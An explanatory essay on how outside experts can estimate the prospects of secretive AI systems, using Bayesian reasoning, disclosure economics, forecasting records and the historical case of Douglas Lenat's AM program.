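# How outside experts can judge the prospects of an unpublished AI system

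## The problem of judging a design one cannot see

AI developers often announce that a system will reach a major milestone, such as learning as well as a person does, without revealing its design. Such an announcement is a *milestone claim*, and an *unpublished system* is one whose design, code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) the developer has not opened to outside study. Investors, officials and journalists then ask *outside experts*, people competent in the field who have no part in the project and no free access to the system, to judge its *prospects*, meaning the probability that it will reach the milestone, and in the promised time if the developer promised one. The experts have only *partial information*, such as a talk, a demonstration, some test scores and perhaps a leak. Economists and philosophers worked on versions of this problem long before AI companies existed,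 asking how anyone can price a secret and how a layperson can tell which expert to believe.

Ilya Sutskever illustrates the difficulty. He co-authored AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and co-founded OpenAI. In 2024 he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company with no product, whose only goal is the one in its name. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with him in November 2025. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary posted the same day, noted that SSI had raised $3 billion and that little else was known about it. Patel asked how training would have to change for models to learn as people do, from few examples and without a teacher marking every step. Sutskever replied that he had a lot of opinions, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He later said of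 the system he had in mind that "we don't know how to build" it. When Patel then pressed him for a forecast, he gave 5 to 20 years.

These statements are consistent, since a researcher can have candidate ideas, not know which will work, and still expect somebody to succeed within twenty years. But they give an outside expert very little to examine. Patel asked only when such a system would exist, so the forecast was not about SSI in particular.

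### Three questions

Much of the trouble with milestone claims comes from treating three questions as one: whether the system does today what its developer claims, whether it will reach the milestone, and by when.

Testing can show what the system does today, if the developer allows it. Sutskever claimed almost nothing on this beyond "quite good progress" over the past year. Whether the system will reach the milestone is harder to judge, because it depends on how the method behaves at a size or on a task that nobody has yet tried. Sutskever argues that humans learn quickly and reliably even in mathematics and coding, for which evolution can hardly have prepared them, so some general principle of learning must make this possible, and a machine could presumably use it too. (He named one possible obstacle, that neurons may do more computing than researchers think.) If the argument is right,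 it supports every one of SSI's rivals as well as it supports SSI, because it shows that some design would work without showing which one.

The date depends on money, hardware and staff as well as on the design. The arithmetic is simple, and people skip it surprisingly often:

P(milestone by date *t*) = P(milestone ever) × P(by *t*, given that it happens at all)

An expert who gives a method a 40% chance of ever working, and a 25% chance of working by 2030 if it works at all, should put the chance of success by 2030 at 10%. A missed deadline is evidence mainly about how soon the method might work, though critics tend to treat it as proof that the method will never work.

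The opposite mistake is to treat a system's present abilities as progress along a known path. In 2023 Microsoft researchers described OpenAI's model GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The Sparks of AGI?*, objected that the description was loose enough to cover a calculator. The problem is the word "early", which turns an observation about what a model can do now into a prediction about what it will become. The tests in the Microsoft paper measure only what the model can do now.

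### Why developers keep designs back

Laboratories usually withhold a system's design because of competition. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing both the competitive landscape and safety. OpenAI had outlined all of these for GPT-3 three years earlier. The GPT-4 report was an early example of withholding such details, which other laboratories soon did too. The safety concerns include misuse, since details of how to build a powerful model could also help someone build a harmful one. Sometimes a design is withheld because the work is unfinished. Sutskever described SSI's ideas as promising ones that he wanted to investigate, to "see if they are indeed promising or not".

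A developer with a promising design and a developer with none would both refuse to share details, so a refusal should barely change an expert's estimate of the system's prospects (its likelihood ratio is close to one).

The commercial motive for secrecy comes from the economics of information. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that competitive markets would probably put too few resources into research, partly because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. The owner cannot easily sell it on the open market, because any one buyer can reproduce it and destroy the owner's monopoly. The buyer has a worse problem, which economists now call Arrow's information paradox. If a company offers to sell a new training principle that fits on one page, a buyer cannot tell what it is worth without reading it, and after reading it no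 longer needs to pay.

Arrow accepted that the paradox disappears if the seller keeps enforceable rights over the use of the information, as a perfect patent would give. He doubted that any law could fully protect those rights, because information is hard to define precisely enough to own, productive use tends to reveal it, and employees change jobs. SSI's co-founder and first chief executive, for example, left for Meta in 2025. Arrow wrote that a buyer who cannot inspect the information may rely on "the average value of information in that class", which is a base rate.

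An outside expert is in the same position as Arrow's buyer, even when nothing is for sale. Anyone who can judge a training method can also reuse it or describe it to someone who will. A developer therefore has the most reason to exclude the experts whose opinions would be most valuable.

A developer can get around the paradox by showing the secret to a single chosen party. In July 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI developers train on, announced an investment in SSI after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that neither side disclosed the sum, and that SSI declared its research "worth scaling" and expected to have ten times its computing power within a year. The investment is real evidence, because NVIDIA saw the research before it paid. But it comes from a supplier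 whose hardware SSI will be using, and everyone else learned NVIDIA's verdict without the reasons for it.

### Grades of access

Between the position of a reader of press releases and that of an engineer inside the company there are many intermediate ones.

| What the outside expert has | What it lets the expert check |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | Who is making it, whether it makes sense, how earlier claims of the kind turned out |
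| Talks and interviews | Whether the idea fits known results and faces the known obstacles |
| Demonstrations the developer picks | That the thing happened at least once, under conditions the developer chose |
| Scores the developer reports | How large an ability the developer claims, and on which test |
| Checkable outputs, such as formal proofs | Whether those particular results are right, however the system produced them |
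| Free questioning of the running system | How it behaves on inputs the expert invents, and where it fails |
| A blind test that someone else scores | Performance on answers the developer could not have known |
| Confidential review of private documents and staff | Whether the developer's account survives follow-up questions |
| Full study of code, weights and training data | How the system works, which parts matter, whether the results repeat |

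The order is only rough. An expert can learn more about a system's performance from a week of blind testing than from months of reading its code, but the test will reveal almost nothing about how the system works.

Being able to question a model can reveal less than it seems to, as GPT-4 shows. Anyone with a subscription could question it, but Marcus complained that outsiders could not see its training data, so they could not tell whether it had reasoned its way to a right answer or had seen the question before. Marcus also relayed the computer scientist Ernie Davis's point that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data. A new problem that a researcher typed in might therefore be a poor test of the next version, which could already have seen it.

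Even the access described in the bottom row leaves a system's prospects uncertain. Sutskever recalled that in the 1990s some researchers had good ideas but computers so small that their demonstrations convinced no one. An outsider who had all their code could have confirmed that the programs did little, but would have learned hardly anything about what the same ideas might do with far more computing power. Patel asked Sutskever how SSI, if it had fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models) and which was brittle. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and anyone else. That may be true, but his answer implies that the insiders were also waiting for results.

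### Choosing whom to believe

Most people who need a judgement will never question the system themselves and must choose between experts who disagree. *Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose without first becoming an expert: the rivals' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the rivals (including credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records.

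A novice usually cannot check the premises of a technical argument. Goldman calls statements of this kind *esoteric*, and those a layperson can check *exoteric*. The novice can still watch two experts debate. If one answers every point and the other never does, that is some sign that the first knows more, though a well-coached expert can fake it. An expert's interests are easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for.

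Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, and that even a novice can use them, because a claim that only experts can judge now may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something about the subject.

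Counting heads is less use than it seems. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees 80% of the time in both cases. This may apply to SSI's backers, which include Alphabet, Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed, Sequoia and GV, Alphabet's own venture arm. If most of them invested because of Sutskever's reputation or because the others had, the full list is no better evidence than the first backer alone.

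Other philosophers dispute parts of this. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. There are certainly exceptions, since a follower who chose a leader carefully, and would have left a bad one, satisfies the inequality. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues that philosophers should give up the novice/expert problem.

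### When the expert is the one kept out

An outside expert judging an unpublished system has the training that Goldman's novice lacks, but doesn't have the facts about its design. This changes how useful each kind of evidence is.

An expert who cannot check an argument's hidden premise can often still tell whether the conclusion would follow from it, and whether the developer has noticed the standard objections. Watching a debate is nearly useless, because the side with the design can always answer that the critic has not seen it. Agreement among outsiders is weak evidence when none of them has seen the design either. Credentials show that a person is able, and Sutskever's are among the best, but they were earned on other designs. Evidence about people's interests is as useful as it would be if the design were public.

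Experts can also use a developer's track record, provided the dates set for the predictions have passed. A forecast of 5 to 20 years made in November 2025 cannot fail before November 2045, so it can't help anyone decide in 2026 whether to trust the forecaster. Experts, unlike Goldman's novice, can judge a developer the way scientists judge their peers, by asking about matters on which the questioner already holds sound opinions. Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls this direct calibration. If a developer is careful and accurate about published work, experts have some reason to trust the developer's claims about the unpublished part.

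Outsiders may learn more through long conversation. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, fluency in its language that a person gains by talking at length with practitioners without doing the work. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists answered the same written questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

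So hands-on study is not the only route to informed judgement. But interactional expertise requires a community to talk with, and the only people fluent in an unpublished design usually work for the developer. If they will answer questions for days, an outsider can learn a good deal of what they know, including which problems worry them. The outsider will also pick up their blind spots, however, and so won't foresee the design's future any better than they do.

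### Whether to judge at all

Some researchers make a serious case that nobody should judge a design they have not studied. Two systems can fit the same one-paragraph description and differ in the single step that makes one of them work. An outsider who calls a hidden method hopeless is guessing at its contents, and one who praises it gives the developer credit for work that nobody has checked. Early judgements are also hard to revise, because an expert who has publicly dismissed a project has something to lose when better evidence arrives. Marcus drew a related conclusion about GPT-4. He wrote that he did not expect Coca-Cola to publish its formula, but that he would not give a company scientific credibility for advances about which it revealed nothing.

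Besides withholding credit, Marcus called for transparency and, failing that, for people to contemplate shutting the projects down. He was judging what a system might do without having seen its design, and it is hard to see how he could have avoided that. Investors and governments also have to make decisions before the evidence is available. SSI had raised more than $7 billion by July 2026 without releasing a notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) was still awaiting its product in late August. Both the investors who put money in and those who declined acted on some estimate of SSI's prospects. For governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe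 an "evidence dilemma" over AI's risks, in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The two camps are partly addressing different questions. An expert has to know what a method is to say that it will or cannot work, but can estimate a developer's chance of success without knowing the method. Arrow's buyer already has a crude estimate from the record of similar offers. An expert who has only that estimate should say so, because people who hear a professor call a secret method unpromising will assume that the professor has seen it.

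## How far partial information should move a judgement

An expert who starts with only the record of similar claims will usually learn something more, perhaps from a demonstration or a test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the revision. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 2% becomes odds of 2 to 98. Each piece of evidence then needs one multiplication:

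odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

### A worked example

Suppose a start-up claims that within two years its unpublished system will learn new tasks from a few examples as well as a person does. The numbers below are assumed only to show the arithmetic. An outside expert starts by giving the claim a 2% chance of being true. The start-up gives an impressive demonstration of its own choosing, then refuses to disclose the design, and later passes a blind test, in which an outside body writes and scores problems the start-up has never seen.

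| Evidence | Assumed probability if the claim is true | Assumed probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Expert's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 2% |
| Demonstration the developer chose | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Refusal to disclose | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.7% |
| Passed blind test | 0.7 | 0.02 | 35 | 49% |

The first step in full is 2/98 × 1.8 = 0.0367, and 0.0367/1.0367 is 3.5%.

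The demonstration is weak evidence because a start-up with a false claim could also have found something impressive to show about half the time. A system that deserves the claim is less likely to pass the blind test than to give a good demonstration (0.7 against 0.9), but the test is far stronger evidence because an undeserving system hardly ever passes. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, passed a test of this kind in 2020.

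In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) proposed measuring evidence with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplications into additions. In base-ten logarithms, the demonstration adds 0.26, the refusal subtracts 0.12 and the blind test adds 1.54, so the blind test counts for about six times as much as the demonstration.

In the example, a claim that passes the test still has a 51% chance of being false, because false claims were so much more common to begin with. People often mistakenly put that chance at 2% because only 2% of false claims would pass.

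The result also depends heavily on the 0.02 chance that a false claim would pass the test. If leaked questions raised that chance to 0.10, the likelihood ratio would drop from 35 to 7 and the final probability from 49% to 16%. An expert with a day to spare should probably use it to find out who wrote the test and who could have seen it, rather than to watch the demonstration again.

### Evidence that overlaps

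Multiplying the ratios together treats the three items as independent given whether the claim is true. This assumes, for instance, that among start-ups with false claims, those that gave a good demonstration are no more likely than the others to pass the blind test. That is doubtful, since a team that can build an impressive demonstration is presumably a better team. The correct method is to estimate how probable each new item is given both the claim and everything already seen.

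Suppose every system able to pass the blind test could also have given the demonstration. Once the expert knows the test result, the demonstration adds no further evidence, so the expert should leave out the demonstration's ratio of 1.8. This lowers the final probability from 49% to 35%.

Treating repeated demonstrations as independent causes a bigger error. Five independent demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would raise the expert's estimate from 2% to 28%. If all five show the same rehearsed ability, the last four add no evidence and the correct estimate is still 3.5%. Enthusiastic articles by five journalists who each watched one of the demonstrations add no evidence either.

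A demonstration is weaker evidence still when the developer chooses what to show. Suppose one system succeeds on 60% of attempts at a task and another succeeds on 10%. If a witness watches a single attempt and it succeeds, that success favours the better system by six to one. But if each developer makes twenty attempts in private and releases a video of the best, the better system is almost certain to produce a success and the worse one has an 88% chance of doing so. A video of a success then favours the better system by only about 1.1 to one, although it looks the same as a video of a single successful attempt.

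The economist Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who holds several facts about a product, cannot misreport them, and faces a buyer with time to take in only a few. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. By the same reasoning, a sensible viewer of a video showing eight solved problems would assume that the developer's other attempts went no better than the weakest of the eight.

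Milgrom's paper also describes the winner's curse, which affects how much an outside expert should infer from a company's valuation. When several bidders estimate something's value and the highest bidder wins, the winner has on average overestimated it, even if the bidders' estimates are unbiased overall. So when investors compete for a stake in a secretive company, the price partly reflects the most optimistic investor's estimate. A high valuation is still some evidence of good prospects, because bidders who know about the curse lower their bids to allow for it.

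### What silence reveals

In the example, the refusal to disclose had a ratio of 0.75, which makes it mildly bad news. By a well-known argument, it should be terrible news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or state a minimum number of apples, but may not lie. A seller whose box holds 100 apples will say so, to get the highest price. Buyers therefore know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 has a reason to speak up too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower number. In the end buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty and that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six. Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not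 falsify them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about anything withheld, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

The start-up's failure to show its design implies that the design is worthless only if several assumptions hold. The seller's statements must be true and easy to check, and the seller must lose nothing by making them. Buyers must know that the seller knows what it is selling. They must also be able to tell when the seller is withholding information, which in Milgrom's model amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

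Trade secrecy violates all of these assumptions to some extent, especially the one about cost. As Arrow pointed out, showing a secret to a buyer can destroy most of its value. In the apple example, if every number of apples is equally likely and opening a box costs the seller 20 apples' worth of value, unravelling stops partway. Only sellers with more than 40 apples open their boxes, so buyers value a closed box at 20, the average of the rest. (A seller with exactly 40 gets 20 either way.) If opening costs more than 50 apples' worth, nobody opens, and a closed box is worth 50, the average of all boxes. Silence is then what Milgrom calls neutral news, a signal that is equally probable whatever the truth is.

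The developer may also not know how good its own design is. Sutskever said SSI aimed to find out whether its ideas were promising, and outsiders cannot tell a developer with bad news from one with no news yet. Even a developer willing to share the facts may find them hard to explain. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who would have to teach a patient four years of medicine to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers.

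So an expert should ask how much the start-up would have lost by making the disclosure it refused. Publishing the design could destroy its business, so refusing to publish is almost no evidence either way. A blind test, in which outsiders send questions and receive only answers, reveals very little. If, say, 20% of start-ups with true claims and 80% of those with false claims would refuse such a test, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers the expert's probability that the claim is true from 3.5% to 0.9%.

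Sellers in real markets disclose much less than unravelling predicts. Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, makes the reasons for this one of its three main theoretical questions. Disclosure costs may be high, or buyers may not be sceptical enough of sellers who stay silent. Researchers can test the second explanation in a laboratory by removing the disclosure costs.

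Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or reports nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer they get, and senders earn more the higher the receiver guesses. If the unravelling argument holds, a receiver who gets no report should guess 1. A receiver who thinks silence is uninformative would guess 3, the average.

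Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. On average, they accurately predicted what receivers would guess, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender reported nothing, both in their guesses and in the beliefs they stated, and senders who withheld low numbers exploited this.

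Players in the game had no innocent reason for secrecy, whereas AI developers may have one. The game shows that people under-react to silence when it really is bad news, but it doesn't support treating every trade secret as bad news. The finding about feedback is more worrying for outside experts, who rarely get any. When a secretive project fails, it usually just stops making announcements, and neither its critics nor its admirers ever find out what it had built.

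A developer that would lose too much by disclosing its design can still guarantee its results. In the second half of the paper, Grossman considers qualities that are too expensive to describe or check, such as how well a car is built. The seller can instead offer a warranty on something easy to observe, such as whether the car breaks down. In Grossman's model, buyers who are offered less than a full warranty conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them. An AI start-up could likewise agree to be paid only when its system passes a named blind test, which would reveal nothing about the design. Deferred payment is more convincing than a promise to refund investors, because a young company may have no money for refunds.

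### The value of waiting for a test

How much an expert should believe on partial evidence is a separate question from what to do about it. In a 1967 note, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, the average value of a decision's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In the setting Good considered, a person can either choose an action now or make a free observation first. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, L. J. Savage and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

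Let the hypotheses be H₁, H₂ and so on, let the possible results of the observation be E₁, E₂ and so on, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of action j if hypothesis i is true. The theorem says that

Σₖ maxⱼ [ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ] ≥ maxⱼ [ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ]

On the left, the person sees the result Eₖ and then picks the best action for it. On the right, the person picks one action to cover every result. The left side cannot be smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still take the action they would have taken without it. The two sides are equal only when the same actions are best whatever the result, so the observation could not have changed the decision.

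Suppose the blind test has not yet taken place, and the expert from the earlier example puts the project's chance of success at 2.7%. Backing the project costs an investor 1 and returns 20 if it works and nothing if it does not (these numbers are also assumed). Backing it makes sense only if the chance of success is above 1/20, or 5%. At 2.7%, the investor would lose 0.46 on average (20 × 0.0268 − 1 = −0.46), so an investor who has to decide today should decline.

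If the investor can see the test result first, the picture changes:

| Test result | Probability of that result | Chance the project works, given the result | Best action | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3.82% | 49% | Back it | 8.82 |
| Fail | 96.18% | 0.8% | Decline | 0 |

The average gain is 0.0382 × 8.82, or 0.34. An investor who declines gains 0, so access to the test is worth up to 0.34 to someone who would otherwise have declined, even though the system will almost certainly fail. Knowing whether the project would work would be worth 0.0268 × 19, or 0.51. The blind test, which reveals no code, is therefore worth about two-thirds as much as perfect knowledge.

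A second demonstration, by contrast, would be worth nothing to this investor. Even if it were independent of the first and went well, it would raise the probability only from 2.7% to 4.7%, which is still below 5%, so the investor would decline either way.

Whether experts should judge a design they have not studied depends on whether the judgement is a provisional probability or a commitment. A *provisional probability* summarises the evidence so far, and an expert can hold 2.7% in March and 49% in April without having been wrong in March. A *commitment* is an act that is hard to undo, such as investing, shutting a project down or, often, publicly announcing that a method can never work. Good's theorem is a reason to put off commitments while easily obtained evidence is on its way, but not a reason to withhold a probability. The calculation of what the test was worth started from the 2.7%,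 and an expert who refuses to give any number before studying a design cannot work out whether the study would be worth doing.

An expert can also state in advance that the estimate is 2.7% now and will be about 49% if the system passes the test. This makes the later revision easier, because the expert has already said they would make it.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions to find out why. Two of these assumptions often fail for unpublished systems. The first is that an expert gives up nothing by observing. Waiting for a test can mean losing the chance to invest, and a 30% chance of that would reduce the value of access to the test from 0.34 to 0.24. An expert who studies a secret design under a confidentiality agreement may also have to stay away from similar research afterwards. The second assumption is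 that observing a system does not change it. Developers can train on the questions that outsiders put to a system, as Ernie Davis complained about GPT-4, and a team that knows which test is coming may spend a year preparing for it and neglect the ability the test was supposed to measure.

### Where the first number comes from

The starting estimate of 2% in the example matters as much as any of the evidence that followed. Together, the three pieces of evidence multiply the odds by about 47. An expert who started at 0.5% would finish at 19%, and one who started at 10% would finish at 84%. Experts normally take their starting estimate from a base rate, which is the share of similar past claims that came true. The difficulty is deciding which claims count as similar.

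In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected too little. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

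Todd, a writer on AI who had been more bullish than most, also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who had predicted such a result, and Marcus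 had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Most forecasters were right about one thing, that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

Other scorecards are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were basically right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised that figure to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70 to 90%, which still makes *AI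 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026.

A different set of claims has a much worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions. The one that came true was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five hand-picked cases are weak evidence. If every success rate is assumed equally likely at the start, one hit in five gives a 90% range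 of 6% to 58% for the success rate.

The two records conflict less than they seem to. A company leader's prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but roughly right by Todd's rule of thumb. An expert who weighed both records fairly would lower their estimate of the example start-up's chance of success within two years by more than their estimate of its chance of eventual success.

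Most of the forecasts behind Todd's results were also about what the best system from any developer would score on a public test, whereas a milestone claim concerns one developer and one hidden design. Suppose the expert reached 2% by multiplying a 20% chance that anybody would reach the milestone in time by a 10% chance that, if anybody did, this start-up would be among them. If Todd's results persuade the expert to double the first figure to 40%, the start-up's chance rises to 4% if the second figure stays at 10%, but that figure may well fall. In March 2025 Todd named four drivers of progress (pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before answering, and software that lets them act as agents), and all four have kept working. The large laboratories already use these methods, so the methods' continued success is a reason to expect more from those laboratories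 and perhaps less from a start-up that claims to have found a replacement.

Forecasting errors can also overlap, much as the five demonstrations did. Todd's own forecasts were too low, especially early on, and Todd says a big reason was uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, and Todd's forecasts of mathematics and coding scores were both too low, which is closer to one surprise than to two. Other forecasters presumably faced the same uncertainty, so it would be a mistake to correct the next forecast as though every low one had been independent evidence of the same bias.

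For a start-up such as Subquadratic, which made a large claim about a system that outsiders could not study, the most relevant reference class would be earlier start-ups in the same position. Nobody keeps a complete list of them, and failures are easier to forget than successes, so a success rate estimated from memory will probably be too high. A sensible expert chooses the class before looking at how its members turned out, tries a broader and a narrower one, and reports the range if they give different rates.

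The choice of reference class also determines which evidence the expert can still count. If the class consists of secretive start-ups with impressive demonstrations, its base rate already reflects the secrecy and the demonstration, so an expert who then multiplies by 1.8 and 0.75 counts both twice. Only the blind test adds new evidence to that base rate.

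## AM, Eurisko and Cyc: judging Douglas Lenat's programs from descriptions and demonstrations

From the mid-1970s until his death in 2023, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AI programs that outsiders had to judge mostly from his own papers, talks and demonstrations. AM, his Stanford doctoral project, explored elementary mathematics and by his account rediscovered much of it. Its successor, Eurisko, was meant to discover its own rules of thumb, and became famous when Lenat won a war-game tournament with a fleet it had helped to design. In 1984 he began Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge that he expected would one day let a computer learn by reading. Experts argued about all three for decades with little evidence. They eventually had more to check than most critics of secret projects do, because Lenat put dates on his predictions for Cyc and the source code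 of AM and Eurisko turned up after he died.

### AM and its critics

AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept a list of small tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and scored each task by the reasons for doing it. It took the highest-scoring task and ran the heuristics that applied to it. These could add tasks to the list or create new concepts. If AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic added a task to look at a more general version of it. AM stored each definition as a short Lisp program, so it could alter a definition and run the new version to see what fit it.

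Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that within an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers, and theorems such as unique factorisation (every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way). The work won him an award from the main international AI conference in 1977. AM could not tell when a result was famous. Lenat regularly interrupted it to look at its results, and when he recognised the prime numbers he gave them their usual name.

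The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram met Lenat in the early 1980s and was dismissive. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalled wondering whether AI demonstrations of the time proved anything or were each "a trivial (if perhaps unwitting) cheat". When he heard that AM had discovered theorems, he asked which ones and what Lenat had put in. The second question was a good one because a program given well-chosen starting concepts and language may discover only what its author has partly supplied.

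Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, took up a similar question by studying the written account. They complained that researchers throughout the field built large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gave others nothing firm to build on, and they used AM as their example. They compared Lenat's description of the program with his list of its heuristics, printed in English in an appendix to his thesis, and asked whether a program built to that description could have done what he reported.

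Parts of the thesis's description of AM were apparently inconsistent or too vague to program from. The thesis described a main loop that simply took the best task and ran the relevant heuristics, but some heuristics had conditions that began "After trying to", which make sense only if the program keeps track of what its other heuristics have attempted. It was also unclear when AM ran the heuristics that propose new tasks. Ritchie and Hanna suspected that the real control program was more complicated than the published one. Some headings in the appendix named the wrong part of a concept, and some heuristics were too vague to program. One rated a certain kind of conjecture as interesting if it was frequently used, with no threshold for "frequently".

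Lenat's answers show how much his critics had worked out without the code. In a draft response from October 1982, he conceded that six pages of their paper were "exactly right" and that they had correctly guessed what the program really did on each point in those pages. AM ran the task-proposing heuristics together whenever the best task's score fell below a threshold. It went through the applicable heuristics twice and kept a detailed trace, which let one heuristic refer to what the others had tried. The 242 heuristics in the appendix were really about 150 pieces of code, some very big, because Lenat had split up the larger ones for readers. But he denied his critics' main suspicion, writing that the control program was as simple as he had reported and that the complications were all in the heuristics.

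Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in 1984 with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed much of the criticism to misreading, but admitted some inconsistencies in the thesis and agreed that Lenat should have provided the code. They explained that AM had changed daily while Lenat was writing it up, and that his short English summaries of long pieces of code had left out exceptions.

Lenat and Brown also gave a new explanation of AM's success. In his thesis, Lenat had credited the heuristics. AM eventually drifted into trivial arithmetic and then ran out of tasks worth doing, which he blamed on its inability to invent new heuristics. He and Brown now thought that much of the program's power came from the close fit between mathematics and Lisp. A mathematical idea can often be written as a short Lisp function, and a small change to that function often gives another meaningful idea,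 whereas small changes to a heuristic nearly always gave rubbish. They had not noticed until they wrote the paper how much knowledge of mathematics Lenat had built into the code for vague phrases such as "not often".

The two explanations imply different prospects for the method. If general heuristics produced the discoveries, a program with more of them, or one that could find its own, might have gone on to new mathematics. There was much less reason to expect success in other subjects if the discoveries came from the fit with Lisp. AM's published results were compatible with both explanations. Lenat had the code and could run the program, but he still spent years believing an explanation he later revised. Failed attempts to extend AM and two persistent critics helped him find a better one.

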